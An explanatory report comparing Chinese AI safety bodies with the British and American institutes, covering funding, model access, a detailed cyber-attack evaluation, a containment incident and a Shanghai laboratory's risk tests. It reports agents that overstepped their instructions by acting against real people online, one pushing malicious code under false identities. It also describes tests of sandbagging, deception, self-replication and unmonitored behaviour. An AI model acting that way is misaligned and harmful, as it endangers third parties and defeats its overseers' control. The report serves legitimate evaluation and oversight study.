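# Whether Chinese AI safety institutions could develop independent evaluation capacity comparable to Western AI security institutes

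## AI security institutes and China's counterpart

An AI security institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for serious risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) counts ten jurisdictions that had launched such a body by February 2025. That month, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris and presented it as China's equivalent.

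A Chinese body with the title of AI security institute would not necessarily be able to test advanced models as well or as independently as the British and American institutes. Governments use the label for organisations with quite different jobs, and some of those organisations test nothing. Most Chinese testing happens outside CnAISDA's own structure, in its member institutions and a few others, so China could have capable evaluators even if CnAISDA itself is weak. The eminence of CnAISDA's members does not prove that anyone in China can examine a powerful model before its release and publish an unwelcome result.

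### Terms

An evaluation is a structured test that measures what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a hundred programs with known flaws and report how many of the flaws it finds.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model with capabilities at or near the highest of its time, such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, in mid-2026. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and test it. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. A model can be both open-weight and close to the frontier.

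A dangerous-capability test evaluates whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example through cyber attacks or biology, or could act outside human control. When UK AISI began work, its plans included testing whether language models make it easier for a novice to launch a cyber attack.

Content security is the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping politically or socially prohibited material out of a system's output. A content-security test might ask a chatbot a forbidden political question and record whether it declines to answer. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to assess their systems, and Singer and colleagues say those assessments are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output.

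"Safety" and "security" are easy to confuse in translation because the Mandarin word *anquan* covers both. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains this double meaning. The word also appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. A Chinese institution that reports an *anquan* evaluation may have tested whether a model helps with nerve agents or whether it insults the state. Observers who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 disagreed somewhat about which meaning now prevails. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, thought the meaning was beginning to widen to include loss of control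 and the misuse of AI for weapons. Both can be right, since Graylin was describing regulators and Triolo mostly researchers.

### How the institutes arose

In November 2023, the British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park, mainly about the risks of the most capable AI models. Its decision to invite China was controversial. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology attended with a delegation of academics, and China signed the resulting declaration alongside the United States, the European Union and others. Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce their institutes. The British one grew out of a government unit called the Frontier AI Taskforce.

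AI security institutes and similar bodies can have three tasks. They can obtain models and test them, including for dangerous capabilities. They can also develop better testing methods and set standards for adequate tests and safeguards, and they can represent their countries in meetings with foreign counterparts. The British and American institutes took on all three. They test models from companies in their own countries for biological and cyber capabilities, and their staff deal with foreign counterparts. They have also worked on "safety cases", structured arguments in which a developer sets out why its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Canada, France and India later spread the mandate over several existing organisations instead of founding a new agency. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced systems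 might be hard to control.

In May 2024, at a summit in South Korea, a number of governments committed to forming a network of AISIs, and in November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened its first meeting in San Francisco. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. Elmgren and Guest asked about its absence that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Observers offered several explanations to DigiChina, and nobody outside seems to know which is correct. Bureaucratic friction in Beijing may have been the cause, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

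*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already described several Chinese candidates that were doing comparable work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was conducting technical research and safety evaluations. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was closely involved in a series of dialogues in which Chinese and Western scientists issued joint warnings about AI risk.

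### The Third Plenum and the contest to be China's AISI

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party held its Third Plenum, a meeting at which the leadership sets its economic and social programme for the next five years. The plenum's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not specify which risks the leadership had in mind. The goal was listed alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests large-scale public danger, but the official explanation was about employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu Province then wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal called for research on frontier safety technology and on the controllability of general-purpose models.

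Many observers expected a Chinese AISI with domestic powers to follow. Chinese specialists had publicly warmed to the idea a month earlier, at BAAI's annual conference, after the American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it on a panel. Singer and colleagues report that several groups appeared to be bidding for the role over the following months. Institutions with suitable names opened in Shanghai in July and in Beijing in September, and websites appeared whose creators claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No official announcement followed for months.

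### Launch, members and leading figures

CnAISDA made its public debut on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. According to a participant's account in Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, the official Chinese delegation, led by Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, kept a low profile, and the new association was one of the more notable parts of China's presence. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the side event. According to the hosts' report, Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), he introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AISI that would represent the Chinese side in dialogue and collaboration with institutes elsewhere.

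The usual English name for China's counterpart calls it an "association" and puts safety before development, but the Mandarin name means "network" and puts development first. Singer and his co-authors suspect that the English name was chosen deliberately for a foreign audience. This is plausible, although Tsinghua's report of the launch kept the Mandarin order in English.

Eight institutions founded CnAISDA, and the list was the same in July 2026 as at the launch.

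| Founding institution | What it is |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The hub; CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there |
| Peking University | Research university in Beijing |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre; on the US Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer, since March 2025 |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | State-backed laboratory that both builds and evaluates models |
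| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute; co-organiser of the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute where Zeng Yi is a professor |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State-linked technical think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Industrial development body under the same ministry |

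CCID is an unusual member because it has little record in AI safety. It works mainly on industrial research, support for trade bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and services to the military industry. Singer et al. guess that it may handle coordination, as it does for industry associations, or may argue for development among members more concerned with safety. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs and which appears to evaluate Chinese models, is not a founding member, although Zeng is among CnAISDA's listed experts.

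Four people matter most for CnAISDA's standing. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, has warned that humanity could be "eliminated" if it does nothing about AI. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the body that published the country's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public spokesperson, though its website did not mention her in mid-2025. Zeng Yi has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks and signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The website also features two people who run testing organisations or departments: Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Wei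 Kai of CAICT. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that in spring 2026 Zhou became chair of a new Chinese standards group, with Wei as one of the vice-chairs. So these people do hold positions with some domestic influence, but outside CnAISDA.

### An uncertain tie to the state

The association's government sponsor is unclear. Fu Ying wrote that it was "established with government support", and Tsinghua made the same claim in its report on the launch. Before the launch, DigiChina found no clear sign that the association was a formal government office, but noted that some members sit under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. Singer and his co-authors speculated in June 2025 that the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency. By October, an official of that commission had publicly confirmed government backing.

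This kind of backing makes CnAISDA a credible partner for foreign institutes. But no ministry has publicly taken responsibility for directing it, and it has no publicly described power over developers.

The network form let the government elevate several competing institutions at once without naming a national champion. It could still assign real regulatory functions later, to a member or another body. Singer and colleagues think official support stemmed mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions, although they believe the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe. They draw on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. These sources are good evidence about the people involved but weaker evidence about the leadership's motives, and Singer and colleagues present their account of those motives only as likely.

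### Built for representation

CnAISDA's founding document, which makes six proposals on international cooperation, fits that reading. The members want the United Nations to be the central forum, with AISIs sharing good practice alongside it, and they want warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". They also ask leading AI countries to help developing ones, including by providing platforms for safety testing. The English version proposes expert panels on risk "identification and assessment", while the Chinese version uses a term meaning "testing and evaluation" instead of "assessment". The members do not commit to testing models themselves in either version.

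Singer and his co-authors concluded that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up for independent testing of frontier models. It also seemed to have no separate staff, research teams or budget. UK AISI, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Their AI Frontiers article that autumn, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), stated more firmly that CnAISDA lacked dedicated staff, its own budget and even a Chinese-language website. It described CnAISDA as more of an engagement platform than the supervision system the Third Plenum had asked for.

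The same team wrote both reports, so the second is an update rather than independent confirmation. The lack of a Chinese-language website is perhaps the most persuasive detail, because anyone could check it and an organisation that meant to oversee Chinese developers would presumably want to address them in Chinese.

Despite its lack of staff, CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels with foreign experts at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Its name also appeared on a slightly expanded version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese AI companies had signed in December 2024, although DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, was not among the signatories of the new version. Several of its members run evaluations, including some on catastrophic risks.

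Triolo argues from this that foreigners are wrong to look for a single Chinese institute on the British model. He thinks China never meant to build one and is instead assembling a distributed network of laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and evaluators, much as it has done in semiconductors and quantum technology. His argument is a useful corrective for observers who look only at CnAISDA and conclude that China has no evaluation capacity. It does not show that the network amounts to a national evaluator, and Triolo does not claim that it does. He says China still has to integrate these strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation.

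### The workshop of July 2026 and after

CnAISDA moved closer to the subject of testing in its second summer, when it held a closed-door workshop on evaluation, standards and cooperation on 18 July 2026, during that year's Shanghai conference. Its Tsinghua hub described the workshop in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies.

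The programme was more technical than the one in Paris. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models, and named misuse, long-horizon loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main categories of risk. Xue spoke on assessing national AI capability, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua on safety benchmarking. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for grading safety capability. The open discussion covered whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety research institutions should play, which CnAISDA has not yet settled in its own case.

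Afterwards the organisers promised that the association would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", promote safety standards and support international dialogue. This is the clearest public link so far between CnAISDA and evaluation. However, research on how to test models is some way from a standing programme that obtains and tests them. The work presented was by CnAISDA's members rather than by the association itself. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units, and the organisers still described CnAISDA as a collaborative network and a platform for dialogue.

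As of early October 2026, no public announcement of a secretariat, dedicated staff, a budget or a new mandate for CnAISDA has come to light in English or Chinese. The association may still have changed, since it publishes little and a ministry could fund a small office without saying so. But Xiao Qian, who is close to the association as deputy director of the Tsinghua security centre that co-hosted the July workshop, writes as though little has changed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argued in September that both China and the United States still had to build significant capacity within government. She described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups know the most about frontier risks while governments hold the power to act. For emergencies she recommended contact points between the two countries'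 relevant agencies, and she did not mention CnAISDA.

The supervision system that the 2024 plenum called for also seems unfinished. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and discussed building systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. President Xi Jinping urged countries to set up much the same systems in his speech at the July 2026 conference, the same week China launched a separate international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up quickly. His call came more than two years after the plenum, and he spoke for the security services, which may understand AI risk very differently from Andrew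 Yao.

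## What evaluation capacity consists of

Any system for controlling AI risks, including the one that Chen Yixin called for, needs someone who can measure those risks. Evaluation capacity is the standing ability to do this: to test advanced models repeatedly, as new ones appear, and to report the results. It has seven parts:

- skills, both in machine learning and in the field of the threat, such as network intrusion or virology
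- access to the models, ideally before the public can use them and with their safeguards switched off
- authority to obtain that access, whether from a law or from an agreement that developers honour
- staff whose main job is testing
- money that outlasts a single project
- computing power to run the models at length
- secure facilities that keep both the models and the tests contained

An institution can have a benchmark and still lack most of the components of evaluation capacity. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and it can go out of date quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level problems in UK AISI's collection of hacking exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber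 capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 the model was completing the six longest tasks in the institute's standard cyber suite on every attempt. Those tasks could therefore no longer measure the limits of its abilities. An institute with evaluation capacity responds by building harder tests, as UK AISI is now doing.

A safety framework is a document that sets out which capabilities would be too dangerous and what a developer should do if a model reaches them. Someone still has to find out whether a model has reached them. That requires good researchers, but a university team without special access has to wait for a model's release, test it with the safeguards on, and find new funding when the project ends.

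### How the UK institute built its capacity

UK AISI, which describes itself as designed "like a startup" within the civil service, has recruited more than 100 technical staff from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute's senior staff therefore understand both how developers build models and how states approach attacks.

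UK AISI's access to models depends on agreements with developers. It has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes, and cannot order a company to hand anything over. Leading developers nevertheless let it test models before public release and give it some insight into how they develop their systems. Developers also let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research.

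Companies have some reason to cooperate with UK AISI, because it finds faults they would want to fix. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had found. But companies that give access voluntarily can withdraw it.

UK AISI wrote testing software called Inspect and published it for anyone to use. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method by which the model attempts them and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and records it. The institute released two more tools in 2025. RepliBench, from April, measures whether a model has the abilities it would need to copy itself without human help. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, from August, helps evaluators isolate the AI agents they test, which are models that use software tools and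 work through many steps on their own. Evaluators elsewhere, including in Shanghai, use Inspect. Of everything UK AISI has built, the software is probably the easiest to copy, and having it is little indication of which models an institution can test.

Specialist partners provide knowledge that AI researchers usually lack. They may not be able to judge whether a model's advice on subjects such as chemical weapons, biological weapons or cyber attacks would work, and some of the knowledge needed to check it is secret. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI's new name, adopted in February 2025, reflected its focus on such risks. On cyber attacks, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on digital defence, which turns findings about models into advice for businesses. UK AISI also works with outside research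 teams and has more than £15 million for grants.

UK AISI has priority access to publicly funded British computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Thorough tests need a lot of computing power. The institute lets a model use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in a single attempt at its simulated networks, so ten attempts can use a billion. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing in which the institute warned that low-budget tests can underestimate a model and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

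### One evaluation, step by step

In April 2026 UK AISI published results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. This test illustrates how an institute turns a concern about AI into a measured result.

An evaluator starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI system to do harm and how. In the test The Last Ones, the attacker already has access to a small, poorly defended company network and directs a model to carry out the rest of the attack alone. Because the threat model assumes this access, the test does not measure whether the model could have broken into the network.

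The evaluator then turns the threat into tasks. UK AISI built an imitation network of many machines in which the model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and other credentials, move from machine to machine, and reverse-engineer software (work out how a program functions without its source code).

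Chaining the steps together makes the test much harder than a set of separate puzzles. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step and no ability to retry would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time. Real agents can retry, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why an evaluator cannot infer from high scores on isolated hacking problems that a model can complete a full attack.

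A human baseline, even a rough one, helps officials interpret a score when they don't know whether 32 steps is a lot. UK AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. For its suite of shorter tasks, the institute timed human experts on just over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It acknowledges that other experts might be faster or slower than those it timed.

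The next stage is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through instructions, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For The Last Ones, the evaluators told the model to attack and gave it network access. They used a fairly standard agent design, in which the model repeatedly reasons, acts and reads the result. The model could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing programs, and other specialist tools. The software condensed the record of earlier work so that the model could continue through long attempts.

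The token budget is part of elicitation too. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expects that it would have gone further with more, so the April result is better read as a minimum. For its suite of shorter tasks, the institute keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it accepts that this understates what the newest ones can do. The smaller budget is defensible for tracking a trend, but a government that wants to know the worst a model could do needs the larger one.

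Repeated runs matter because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A model with a 30% success rate would fail five attempts in a row about 17% of the time. With ten attempts, the number UK AISI gave Mythos Preview, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 3%.

Evaluators then score the runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished but averaged 16. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same zero as a model that could not get started, and would have had less warning that a later model would complete the attack.

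An evaluator has to review what the model did before relying on its scores. Mythos Preview failed in April on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network built around industrial control equipment. UK AISI found that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A success can also be misleading. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a tester who checks only the final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way.

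Finally, the evaluator states which conclusions the results support. UK AISI concluded in April that the model could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It drew no conclusion about well-defended systems because the simulation had no human defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute published these limits and practical advice for organisations alongside the scores, and said future simulations would include active defences.

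The result was soon out of date. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint from Anthropic, a later saved version of the same model, had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator with access to only one version of Mythos Preview would have missed the improvement, which is a good reason to treat access as ongoing rather than one-time.

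### Why containment is part of capacity

To find out the most a model can do in a cyber attack, an evaluator has to switch off the model's safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack a target. This is dangerous if the model can reach real systems.

In July 2026, UK AISI compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the institute had left internet access open so that the agents could download the tools they needed. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused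 the code. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents used an internet connection that the institute had given them and did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that separates them from the institute's other systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its instructions. The prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in other runs where they had what they needed.

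The behaviour began on 25 July, but staff did not notice it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute had no monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran. It is now adding this, along with tighter network controls and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also plans an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

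One of the best-resourced public evaluators in the world made this mistake using settings that it describes as common practice in the field. A less experienced institution testing equally capable agents would presumably run a greater risk. Testing such agents safely requires network engineers, live monitoring and people with the authority to stop an experiment immediately. An evaluator without them would have to run a weaker test or accept the danger. Developers also have good reason to ask about containment before they lend anyone a model with its filters off.

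### Britain and the United States compared

The British institute is not typical, and a Chinese evaluator that matched the American one would look quite different from one that matched the British one. The American institute has changed its name again since becoming CAISI. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The website of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now gives the institute's official title as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI).

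*Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, October 2026) puts UK AISI's budget at almost $90 million a year and CAISI's at $15 million. The British figure agrees with the institute's own figure of £66 million per financial year. That is about $89 million at the rate used that month in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million.

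The American figure of $15 million combines an appropriation and a loan. Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026 allows "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Transformer reports that the other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The Associated Press gives CAISI's budget as $10 million, apparently leaving out the loan. So $15 million is a fair estimate of what CAISI has to spend this year, but at most $10 million of it is a regular appropriation.

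The gap will probably widen. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that Britain's 2025 Spending Review assigned UK AISI £240 million over several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026, without saying over how many years. A US House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Another draft would have authorised $100 million, but Transformer judged in July that it had almost no chance in the current Congress.

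UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, by Transformer's count. The American team is small but well regarded, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI.

The two are much closer in their access to models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government can take part. CAISI has this access with about a sixth of the British institute's budget, so budget is a poor measure of access. Being a US government body probably helps, since the leading developers are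 American companies and have strong reasons to keep their own government informed.

Neither institute can compel a developer to cooperate or to act on a finding. They differ more in what happens to their results. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the US government restricted them in 2026, but Transformer found little sign that CAISI's evaluations influenced the decision. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. NIST lists one for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, so the ban may have come later in the month or may not cover foreign models. In November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and CAISI had no permanent director. UK AISI, by contrast, published a detailed account of its own failure in July.

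For a Chinese evaluator, "comparable to Western institutes" could mean comparable to CAISI or to the British institute, two quite different standards. A modest grant would match CAISI's budget, but matching its access would require China's leading developers to hand over unreleased models dozens of times, some without safeguards. Matching the British institute would also require a larger permanent staff, expensive long-running tests and regular publication.

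Neither institute's capacity is permanent. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If they stop working on tests, that would be a serious loss for such a small body. Britain's new government decided in 2026 to disband the department that housed UK AISI and fold its work into a larger one. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko warned in the House of Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models.

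## Technical competence: what Chinese institutions have tested

Technical competence is the ability to design a dangerous-capability test, run it well and interpret the result correctly. Outsiders can judge it more easily than any other part of evaluation capacity, because anyone can check published methods and scores. An institution may keep its best work secret, so its publications show only the minimum it is capable of. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a founding member of CnAISDA, has the fullest published record in China.

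### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's report of July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven kinds of severe risk. Thirteen were open-weight models. The other five were proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the laboratory accessed through the developers' official interfaces. Eight of the 18 were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

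The laboratory judged the models by a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The assessment of each risk covers where a model would operate, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of one. Models that do not reach the yellow line are in the green zone and may be deployed routinely with monitoring. In the yellow zone, a developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release, and in the red zone it should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory placed no model in the red zone.

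| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; attacking practice systems without human help | All models green |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusal of dangerous requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of other models | Most models yellow |
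| Strategic deception | Honesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Behaving differently when told that nobody is monitoring | All models green |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Cooperating with other AI agents to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

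All seven areas in the report concern dangerous capabilities or tendencies, which shows that Chinese institutions test for more than content security.

**Cyber offence.** The first experiment used CyBench, a public set of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each problem once, with up to three answers and 30 messages. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, at 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini each solved 22.5%. The fastest human competitors had taken less than 11 minutes to solve almost all the problems that any model solved. The models also rarely recovered from mistakes, and 83 of their 90 successes came with the first answer.

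For the second experiment, the laboratory built its own benchmark, PACEbench, which has 15 scenarios. Nine involve a single known software flaw, three involve several machines at once, one is a chain of attacks across two connected networks, and two put a firewall in front of the target. Models had five attempts at each scenario, with up to 150 steps per attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with 41.7 out of 100, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 13.3. No model completed the chain of attacks. A few broke into the first machine but could not use it to reach the next. Some of the strongest models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a well-configured one.

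The laboratory set its yellow lines at a 40% success rate on CyBench and a score of 50 on PACEbench. Every model scored below both, but the laboratory would not rule out that frontier models had crossed the lines. It proposed no test for the red line because existing benchmarks are too unrealistic. A proper test would need detailed simulations of critical infrastructure and the judgement of security professionals.

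The laboratory relied on public question sets for biology and chemistry. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find an error planted in a laboratory protocol that would make the protocol fail. Human experts find the error 38.4% of the time, compared with 45.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 44.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% and human experts scored 79%.

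All the models beat the expert score of 60.5% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The weakest, a small model from Meta, scored 71.6%. This result is probably due more to the test than to the models, since the expert score came from only two people, who worked without reference materials.

The laboratory also measured how often models refused dangerous requests. On one set of biological prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% when allowed to reason first, and DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8%. Models refused less often in chemistry, where Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3% of one set of explicitly harmful questions.

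For protocol troubleshooting, the yellow line is an average error rate of 41.3%, the level of human experts across the two tests. The closest model, o4-mini, averaged about 45%. The laboratory acknowledged that it had made little effort at elicitation. It also cautioned, sensibly given the small gap, that models might already be past the line with more elicitation.

The yellow lines for hazardous knowledge are weaker because they average a model's knowledge and its refusals into one score. Refusals to discuss pathogens can therefore offset a model's extensive knowledge of them. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that its developer controls, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and 13 of the 18 models were open-weight. The British and American institutes often test models with the safeguards off to measure knowledge separately from refusals.

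**Persuasion.** This was the largest experiment, with 8,913 human participants. Each discussed three topics, such as nuclear power or the use of AI in sentencing, with a model instructed to change their mind. They rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10 before and after. Claude Sonnet 4 moved people in the intended direction 63.1% of the time, compared with 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B.

The yellow line was a 60% success rate, and only Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded it with human participants. But the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone "due to their effective influence on humans". That classification depends on a parallel experiment in which the models tried to persuade o4-mini, and eight out of ten exceeded 60%. The laboratory itself found that models are much easier to persuade than people. It also didn't describe a control group of people who discussed the topic with a neutral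 model, so some participants might have changed their ratings anyway.

**Deception and loss of control.** To test honesty, the laboratory used MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then puts it in a situation where lying would be useful. Claude Sonnet 4 stuck to its stated belief in 93.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 45.2%, the lowest score. No model fell below the yellow line of 40%.

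The test of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is less convincing. The laboratory told models to aim for particular scores on 200 general-knowledge questions and measured how closely they complied. When the target was below its normal score, DeepSeek-V3 missed it by an average of 11 percentage points, so it could underperform on command fairly accurately. A model would need this ability to deceive its evaluators, but the test does not show that any model would underperform without being asked.

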